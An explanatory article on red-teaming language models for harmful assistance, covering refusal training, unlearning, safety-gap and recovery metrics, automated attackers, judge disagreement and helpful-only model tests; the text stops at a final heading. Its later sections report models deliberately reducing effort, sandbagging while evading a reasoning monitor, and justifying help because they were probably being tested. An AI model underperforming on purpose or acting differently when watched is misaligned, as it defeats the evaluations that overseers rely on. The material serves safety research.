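# Red-teaming language models for harmful assistance before release, and whether refusal training removes the underlying capability

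## What is tested before release, and what removing a capability would mean

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make the model or its safeguards fail, to find the failures before somebody else does. Much of this work concerns harmful assistance, which means answers that would help a person carry out serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Developers do this testing before they release a model. They also train the model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. After this training, a model will usually turn down a request for help with nerve gas, but it may still be able to give that help. This matters because refusals sometimes fail, and if the model still has the knowledge, anyone who gets past the refusal can get it.

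### When a model learns to refuse

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to produce text. Developers set those numbers in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has learned a good deal of chemistry because that helps it predict text about chemistry, but does not yet behave like an assistant.

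Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. When the reward is based on human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, the reward can instead be based on an automatic check of the answer. Developers use the same methods to train refusals, by adding examples in which the reply politely declines a dangerous request and by rewarding the model for declining. The part of post-training meant to make behaviour safe is called safety fine-tuning.

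Refusal training happens after the model has already acquired the knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe pretraining as giving a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as eliciting them in a form people can use. Refusal training rewards refusals, and a model can earn that reward through a small change that detects dangerous requests and redirects the reply, without forgetting anything. This is a reason to expect the knowledge to survive, but it isn't proof, since fine-tuning can alter any weight in the network and might damage knowledge along the way. A developer who wants to remove the knowledge itself has to filter the material out of the pretraining data or try to erase it afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

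### The model and the system around it

Most people use a language model as one component of a larger product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A company can add classifiers, separate automated systems that read requests, answers or the model's internal activity and block what looks harmful. It can also verify account holders' identities, restrict some functions to vetted users, and monitor for suspicious patterns of use.

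*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its own strategy, distinguishes these layers. Refusal training and any suppression of knowledge act on the model, while monitoring and access restrictions act on the system. Security against theft has its own heading, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the system's protections. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, choose to put every user in that position. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that filters and account checks cannot bind a person who runs the model on their own machine, which leaves only the safeguards in the weights.

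The distinction also affects how far anyone can trust a test result. When a chat product blocks a request, a tester who sees only the output often cannot tell whether the model declined or a classifier stepped in. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about outside audits in general, arguing that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. A product can therefore appear very safe in tests even if the model inside it would answer almost any request. That may be good enough for the product's customers, but the filters offer no protection if the model's weights leak.

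### What the testers want to know

Pre-release testing covers three easily confused questions: whether the model will help with harmful requests by default, whether someone can make it help, and how much its help would matter.

Default behaviour is the easiest to measure. Testers send the model a list of plainly worded harmful requests and count the refusals. The refusal rate measures little more than how often the model would refuse a careless or unskilled user.

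A red team tests whether anyone can make the model help by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past the safeguards. It may also retrain the model if it has the access. If the team fails, that shows only that it could not succeed with the time and tools it had. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore treat tests of the finished, safeguarded model as a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do with it. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating by making the test harder for the safeguards, either by giving the red team full knowledge of them or by loosening the thresholds at which they trigger.

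How much the help would matter depends on the underlying capability, meaning what the model can do when it is well prompted and does not refuse. Refusals make this hard to measure, so developers may build a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. They can test it with multiple-choice questions or practical tasks using software tools, or have experts grade its free-form answers. They can also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a difficult task with the model than with the other resources available to them. Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards.

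All of these scores depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's best performance. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twentyfold, so testing without them could have greatly understated the model's ability. They concede that there is always another way to improve a score, and that nobody knows how much elicitation is enough.

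According to Shah and colleagues, capability tests show whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming shows whether they are sufficient. Bowen and colleagues consider the combinations of capability and refusal. A model that lacks dangerous capabilities but agrees to every request may still be fit for release, although its developer should worry about the next model. A model that has the capabilities but refuses consistently may be acceptable on a company's own servers, with restrictions, but its weights should stay private. Ranking these two models by refusal rate would put them in the wrong order for an open-weight release.

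### The safety gap

The safety gap is a difference of two scores: a model's score on dangerous tasks without its safeguards, minus its score with them. Dombrowski and colleagues would ideally obtain both scores from realistic dangerous requests paired with expert answers. They know of no such benchmark, and publishing one would be a hazard in itself. Their substitute is a product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

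Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are mostly harmless individually. Compliance is the share of requests it complies with from a separate list of openly harmful ones. A hypothetical model with 70% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, the score rises to 0.63, and the safety gap is about 0.6.

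To keep refusals from affecting the accuracy figure, the toolkit compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply and takes the most probable letter as its answer. This gives an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal. The product is still a rough measure, because it assumes that a model is about as accurate on harmful requests as on exam questions, and because a fully compliant model that knows nothing would score 0.25, the same as guessing.

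### A test for removal

A wide safety gap shows that the safeguards are suppressing a capability the model still has. A low score with the refusals gone is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be absent or may be present in a form that ordinary questions no longer elicit. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey, warned that unlearning techniques "often suppress rather than fully remove" capabilities, so that a model can appear to lack an ability that a little further training would restore.

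Nobody can check whether a model still has a capability by looking for an entry in its weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is unlike a database in this way, and that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals. A usable definition has to rest on something testers can measure, such as the effort needed to restore the capability. By that measure, a capability is suppressed if a small effort restores it, and removed if restoring it takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

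The definition depends on a comparison with a model that was never taught the capability, and that comparison is expensive. Bogen and colleagues note that the unlearning literature calls retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the "gold standard". For a leading system, that means a second development effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of one such effort at hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers therefore mostly make the comparison on small models.

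Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did so with chess. Some of their models never received a training signal on how to reply to check, when a player's king is under attack. Others learned the skill and then lost it after the researchers withdrew the signal or applied an unlearning method. Starting from the same score, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as the models that had once had it. One unlearning method did especially badly, with the skill returning within 12 steps of further training that still contained no signal on replies to check. By the definition above, these methods had suppressed the skill. The ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7 for a grammatical skill in models trained on web text, where the attempted removal had never lowered performance to the untaught level.

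In the same experiments, chess models that had never been taught the skill also learned it quickly. The most advanced of them needed less than 1% of the tokens that a blank network needed, or 3% to 8% counting the steps that restart training. Comparison with a blank network would therefore make a skill look suppressed even if the model had never had it. The fair baseline is a model that was never taught the skill but has made equal progress on everything else.

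Leaving a subject out of training also doesn't necessarily make a model ignorant of it. Chess models trained only on games without checks still gave the top rank among legal replies to the move actually played in 65% to 68% of test games, compared with 68% to 71% for models whose training included checks. Chess is very different from weapons work, but a model that knows a lot of ordinary biology could plausibly fill in missing information in the same way.

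The comparison fits into one number, the recovery fraction. The name and the formula are notation used here for clarity, not a standard measure:

recovery fraction = (score after effort − score of a never-taught model) ÷ (original score − score of a never-taught model)

A value of 1 means that the effort fully restored the capability, and 0 means that the model still does no better than one that never saw the material. The fraction means little without knowing how much effort was used, since enough training will teach any capable model almost anything.

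The effort also has to retrieve old knowledge without supplying it. To do this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly erased facts, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose a multiple-choice exam covers a dangerous subject, with four options per question, so guessing scores 25% (all numbers here are invented). A model trained to refuse declines 96 of every 100 questions and gets 3 of the other 4 right, so it scores 3%. The same model without its refusals scores 75%. A comparable model that never saw the material scores 35%, because its general knowledge rules out some wrong options. Each model then gets the same short retraining on a part of the subject that the exam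 doesn't cover.

| Invented model | Questions refused | Exam score | Score after a little retraining | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model | 96% | 3% | 73% | 0.95 |
| Same model without refusals | 0% | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Never saw the material | 0% | 35% | 39% | 0.10 |
| Never saw the material, trained to refuse | 96% | 1% | 39% | 0.10 |
| "Erased" model, knowledge suppressed | 0% | 36% | 71% | 0.90 |
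| "Erased" model, knowledge removed | 0% | 36% | 39% | 0.10 |

For the refusing model, the calculation is (73 − 35) ÷ (75 − 35) = 0.95. A short retraining restored nearly all of its capability but moved the never-taught model by only four points, which means the capability had been suppressed, not removed. If the never-taught model had also jumped to 73%, the retraining would have taught the subject, and the test could not have distinguished suppression from removal.

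The developers of the two "erased" models tried to delete the knowledge. Both models answer every question and score 36%, so an ordinary exam can't distinguish them. After retraining, one scores 71% and the other 39%, the same score the never-taught model reaches. The second result is what removal would look like, at least at this level of retraining effort. To meet the full definition, that model and the never-taught one would have to keep improving at the same rate until they reached 75%. A real model might fall in between, at 0.4 for example, and it would then be most honest to report the number and the effort without applying either label.

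The safety gap should be compared with the same baseline. The refusing model has a gap of 72 points (75 − 3), but the never-taught model with refusal training also has a gap of 34 points (35 − 1), none of which comes from dangerous knowledge. Those 34 points come from guessing and general knowledge, which raise the score again once the refusals are removed.

In the example, the refusal rate is 96% both for the model trained on the subject and for the one that was not. In a real experiment, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the pretraining data of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and it scored near chance on two medical exams. When they then trained it to refuse medical questions, it learned readily and refused them twice as often as a model whose pretraining data included the medical text.

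## How people and automated attackers search for harmful answers

A model can refuse every request on a test list and still answer a harmful request that isn't on it. Red-team exercises search for such requests. The organisers usually start by choosing which harms to look for and who will look, then write instructions, let the testers attack the model, judge its answers, change the model and test it again. Choices at every step affect how many failures the testers find, so the results of two exercises are hard to compare.

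### Choosing the harms, the testers and the version

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a campaign with outside testers. OpenAI staff usually pick the first subjects to test, because they have seen the early test results and have an idea of where the new model will be stronger. Ideally, they pair each subject with a question about who could be harmed and by whom. In cybersecurity, for example, they might ask whether the model makes part of an attack faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise.

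Testers rarely find harms outside the scope of their test. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse sets of adversarial prompts. They concluded that these practitioners' ideas of risk tend to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. Most such datasets are in English. A tester who reuses a list of standalone questions in English will learn little about how a model behaves in a long conversation in Hindi.

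An organiser can hire many ordinary people or a few specialists as testers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some workers asked the model for help making bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the replies.

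OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. In the report's system card, a document describing the model's risks and safety tests, OpenAI acknowledges that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

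The organisers must also decide which version of the model to give testers. An early snapshot can reveal what a model can do before it has safeguards, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that it may be awkward to use and that later changes can make the findings obsolete. The experts who tested GPT-4 had trouble getting useful results from the base model. They worked instead with an early version that followed instructions but had minimal safety training, and then with versions that had some of the planned safeguards.

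### What the testers are told

Ganguli and colleagues told their crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide what counted as harmful. They gave a short list of example topics but let workers choose others, to encourage creativity. Nobody tried to get malicious code out of the models, although the training data included Python. The researchers later acknowledged that they could have mentioned code in the instructions.

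Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much such wording matters, using a language model in place of human testers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including the Anthropic one, and rewrote each in nine ways, naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, for a total of 45 versions. The same model then followed each version to write 100 attacks against each of five open-weight models, 22,500 in all.

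Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when their instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined harm did worse than those that left it undefined (15.1% against 18.7%). Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks written from the broad phrase "physical harm" succeeded 13.9% of the time, but naming a particular poison cut this to 5.3%, apparently because explicit requests set off refusals. But for psychological harm, the most specific instructions did best.

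After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. An exercise that finds few failures may therefore reflect its instructions almost as much as the model. The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than those for the level of detail, because each of the five source texts either had them or lacked them, so other differences between the texts could explain those results. People might also respond to instructions differently from a model.

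### Attacks by people

The crowdworkers at Anthropic made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The simplest was a plain language model given one example conversation to imitate. The second was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In the third, called "rejection sampling", the model drafted 16 replies and a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the same scoring model supplying the reward.

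Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because their replies were evasive. The 14 examples made little difference, though they had seemed to work well in earlier tests with fixed prompts.

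The trend with size calls for some caution because it appears in the automatic harmlessness score, which reinforcement learning had trained those models to maximise. The crowdworkers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size.

The attacks were also less varied than their total suggests. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of them, and some repeatedly filled in the same template to earn money faster. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common themes, and much of the dataset therefore concerns offensive output more than harmful assistance. When the researchers informally tested the models themselves, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the dataset.

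### Attacks by other models

A language model can write test questions far faster than a person can. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model generate questions, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model answer them, and a classifier flag offensive replies. They asked the first model only for a list of questions to ask someone. Of the 500,000 questions it produced, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

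The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for provoking offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but training had steered it to one weakness, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A high success rate is useful for imitating a determined attacker, but testers need variety to learn how many different weaknesses exist. Perez and colleagues found that methods with higher success rates produced less varied questions.

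An attacker trained this way also learns only what its judge can recognise. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that the usual content-safety classifiers were trained on few examples of malware or data theft, and that an attacker rewarded by one of them might produce only profanity. They instead described each goal in plain language, had a large model write a marking scheme for it, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using those schemes to reward its attacks. Qwen3-8B improved even on goals held back from training, and became an effective attacker despite its earlier safety training.

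All of these methods look for individual prompts. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of ordinary request that tend to get bad answers. A category is a short description, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model proposes categories and another writes realistic questions that fit them. The target model answers the questions, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a chosen principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. The category's score combines the scores of its questions. A filter marks down questions that openly ask for bad behaviour, because the aim is to find failures that an innocent user would run into.

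The researchers searched in two ways. In the first, they trained the model that proposes categories with reinforcement learning so that it would find higher-scoring ones. In the second, a strong model looks at the worst individual questions found so far, describes what they have in common, and tests variations on that description. Across seven models and 12 principles, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions. The answers they found included enthusiastic recommendations for illegal contraband. In one case, a question about future technology was much more likely to produce talk of AI ruling humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a list.

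Most of these failures concern a model's character and would not help anyone build a weapon. The method is still useful for testing harmful assistance because it can find harmful requests that a model answers without a jailbreak. A category of prompts that cause failures also predicts more about real use than one strange prompt does.

### Judging the answers

Researchers usually summarise a red-teaming exercise by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Human judges often disagree. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the Anthropic crowdworkers' conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the five-point rating to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

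Automated judges are more consistent, but each one applies its own definition of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight automated judges on identical answers from two small Llama models. One author labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. Their figures for four of the judges work out as follows:

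| Judge | Labelled successes found (of 48) | False alarms | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 48 | – | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's estimate of the success rate is the closest to the rate from human labels, even though it misses nearly three-quarters of the successes, because its false alarms offset its misses. Many of those false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable than Llama-2, while the HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, though the human labels showed little difference. The measured rate also depends on the cutoff for success. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a 3 or above counted as success and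 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Large differences are more reliable. All eight judges scored a second, much stronger attack at least 58 points above the first. But a difference of two or three points between models in separate papers could easily come from the judges. The hand labels are only a reference point, since they come from one person.

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a judge catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 109 answers, giving a measured failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. People can weed out the false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but this won't reveal the harmful answer that the judge missed.

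A judge may also count an incorrect answer as harmful. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance (the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (the output could cause harm). Under their labelling rule, step-by-step instructions for a weapon or a hack counted as a success even if the steps would not work. This is a reasonable way to test refusals, since the model should have declined, but it doesn't separate working instructions from ones with a fatal mistake. If an answer has ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole answer has only about a 35% chance of being right.

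Checking whether an answer is correct takes expertise, and Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more of it as models improve. A judge can also assess how much an answer adds to what the user already has. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an automated attacker that OpenAI trained mainly on prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads). In the part of training that dealt with refusals, they scored each answer by how close it came to the most harmful answer possible. They discarded attacks that already contained the dangerous material and asked only for a translation or similar reworking, because the user would learn nothing new. Testing whether a person could use the answer still requires an uplift trial.

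### Fixing the model and testing it again

After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They also turn good attacks into repeatable tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. OpenAI also ran several rounds of expert testing on GPT-4 while adding safeguards.

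Attacks can also be used as training data. Ganguli and colleagues showed their crowdworkers two replies at each turn and asked which was more harmful. They used those choices to train the scoring model used in their two strongest defences. A model trained on a collection of attacks may learn to resist those attacks and few others. Wallace and colleagues give this risk as a reason for building an attacker that keeps training alongside the model it attacks.

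Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a repeatable test suite. The two products share the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, while Mythos 5 goes only to vetted partners, without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic sent both plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of answers that did not assist the harm. It also sent harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal. Some results are for the programming interface (API) alone, and others are for the claude.ai website, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model).

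| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the API is within the margin of error, so the extra classifiers had no visible effect on this broad list. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers separately. The website's instructions cut Fable 5's harmful answers from 3.1% to 1.5%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

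Fable 5 did worse in longer conversations than on single requests. Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona, a goal and tactics for a simulated user, a Claude model played that user, and a grader checked whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On child safety, Fable 5 gave harmless answers to 100% of single requests on the API but handled 88% of conversations appropriately. On suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99% and 58% (±14 points). With the website's instructions, both conversation scores rose to 96%. The self-harm test also penalises poor support for a person in distress, which is a serious failure but differs from helping an attacker.

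Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts. In one test, the simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones amounted to together. But it sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary at the start of a conversation, before the user's purpose was clear, for example in a conversation about conventional weapons.

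### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Low failure rates add up when people can keep trying. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1%, 100 attempts give a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer, and 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance. At the 3.7% rate that Perez and colleagues measured, 20 random questions from their set would have had a 53% chance of drawing at least one offensive reply. The formula also helps explain the low scores in long conversations. If each turn has a 5% chance of going wrong, only 60% of ten-turn conversations finish without an error.

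The same reasoning shows how little a clean test proves. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

On the API, Mythos 5 gave harmless answers to all 300 harmful requests in an election-integrity test, but its true failure rate on requests like those could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Fable 5, which has the same weights, failed twice on the same test, for a score of 99.33%. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, Anthropic would need 30,000 attempts without a failure.

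Both formulas are unreliable if the attempts are not independent or p varies. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average p is 1%, and the first formula gives a 63% chance of success in 100 attempts. But someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance. For the second formula, 300 rewordings of one idea are closer to a single test than to 300, so the bound of 1% would be much too optimistic.

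More worryingly, skilled attackers learn from each refusal, so p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises as they go. If p starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the attacker has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 5% if p stays at 0.1%.

Wallace and colleagues used an attacking model to try to make a target model break its operator's instructions. The attacker either made independent attempts or revised its attack based on the results of earlier ones. With the same number of queries, the attacker that could revise succeeded more often, and its advantage was greatest when it had many queries. Therefore, even if a model resists thousands of unconnected prompts, testers can't reliably conclude that it would resist a patient attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

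Attackers also share what they find. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, everyone who copies it has a high chance of success on each attempt, even if finding it took many attempts. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the risks of red-teaming, and advise developers to tightly control who can see the results.

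## Testing the same model with its refusals trained away

A red team that gets no harmful answers can't tell whether the model is unable to help or is refusing to. Developers can find out by giving the same tasks to a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse. If that version does well on tasks the released model declines, refusal training has left the ability in place. This comparison is the most direct evidence developers have, because the two versions share their pretraining and much of their later training.

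### How developers make one

Such a version is often called the "pre-mitigation" model, which suggests a copy saved just before safety training began. Bowen and colleagues point out that there may be no such copy, because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, developers have to build the helpful-only version deliberately. Anthropic describes its own as variants with the harmlessness safeguards "trained away".

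A copy saved before refusal training can show that the model had an ability at that point, but refusal training could still have damaged that ability. Retraining a model that already refuses to comply with requests gives better evidence, because any earlier ability it still shows must have survived refusal training. The retraining could teach the model some of the subject, but a modest set of examples of compliance is unlikely to turn a model that knows no virology into one that outscores virologists.

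Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's classifiers but has the same refusal training, so Anthropic made a separate helpful-only version for some of its tests.

### Claude Mythos 5 and known biological weapons

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few experts whose skills a team would need to develop a new weapon.

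Anthropic ran the automated CB-1 tests on the helpful-only version, because an ordinary Claude model refuses parts of some of them and would score too low. Anthropic's expert red-teamers and the participants in its human trials also generally used this version. Anthropic ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final Mythos 5, because they involve predictions and designs that look harmless and the ordinary model doesn't refuse them.

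The CB-1 tests were of three kinds. The first was a pair of long virology tasks that required an end-to-end plan for acquiring a pathogen. The second was a set of virology questions, many with images, about laboratory problems. The third required DNA designs that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. The system card lists these scores under the name Claude Mythos 5, although they come from the helpful-only version.

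| Test | Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability | Mythos 5, helpful-only | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (average expert) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DNA screening | 10 of 10 pathogens, for the lower level of concern | 2 of 10 | – | – |

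The clearest result is on the virology questions, where the model scored two and a half times as high as the average expert. Its lower score on the first long task may have little to do with knowledge. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that earn marks, and the company does not regard the difference as a real loss of ability.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model. It calls these scores one indicator among several, and would have put the model in this class unless it had found strong evidence against doing so.

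The system card doesn't give the refusing version's scores on the same tests, so readers can't calculate a safety gap from it. They can only compare two separate findings. The released model refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, and a closely related version without the refusals outscores virologists. Together, these make it very unlikely that refusal training removed the model's knowledge of virology, but they don't show whether it reduced the model's ability slightly or not at all.

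The CB-2 tests show what the final model can do when it has no reason to hold back, though they don't measure refusals. In one, the model had to predict the properties of RNA sequences and then design better ones. Anthropic's partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5's average score beat the 75th percentile of this group on design and the 90th on prediction. In the other test, Mythos 5 had the highest median score of all the models tested at predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly.

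### Whether the helpful-only model held back

A helpful-only model that still hesitates will score below its ability, just as a refusing one does. To check for this, Anthropic drew 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 1,700 came from the CB-1 tests of the helpful-only version. The rest came from tests of Mythos 5 itself, 240 on AI research and 500 on cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, including cases where the model only considered doing so. It also gave a score for anything else that seemed concerning. A researcher then reviewed every transcript that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

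In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper attempt. In two others, both on the DNA screening test, its written reasoning showed that it had chosen, for safety reasons, not to try very hard to defeat the screening. In the ninth, which had nothing to do with harm, the model declined to cheat on a speed test for a program.

The grader flagged 8 of the 1,700 helpful-only transcripts, or about 1 in 200. This is probably an undercount, because the grader could only mark hesitation that showed in the transcript. A model that gave a worse answer without any sign of hesitation might have passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related result in which the model was told to underperform and hide it. The model got questions wrong on purpose, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of those answers.

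Anthropic thinks the hesitation had little effect on its conclusions, for three reasons. The model generally helped even after expressing concern. It was also open about the weaknesses of its work, so an expert using it would probably have noticed any reluctance and worked around it. And several of the tests that mattered most to Anthropic's overall judgement, such as the CB-2 tests, were not harmful enough to make the model hesitate.

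The third reason is sound for CB-2 but doesn't support the CB-1 scores. The two cases of reduced effort also came from the test on which the model fell furthest short of its benchmark, with 2 pathogens out of 10. Anthropic notes that designs that are better at evading screening tend to be worse at assembling, and that models make similar compromises purely to complete the task. The reluctance may therefore not have lowered the score, but 2 out of 10 is still best read as a minimum.

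In one transcript, the model justified helping partly by saying that it was probably being tested. Anthropic saw milder versions of this in several others. It also used another helpful-only Claude model to run about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only version, and compared the results with those for Mythos 5. Autonomous misbehaviour stayed very rare. One of the largest changes was that the model's actions matched its stated views less well, apparently because it would acknowledge that an AI shouldn't cooperate with misuse and then cooperate, which suggests that the training had not fully removed the disposition behind the refusals.

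### An imperfect stand-in

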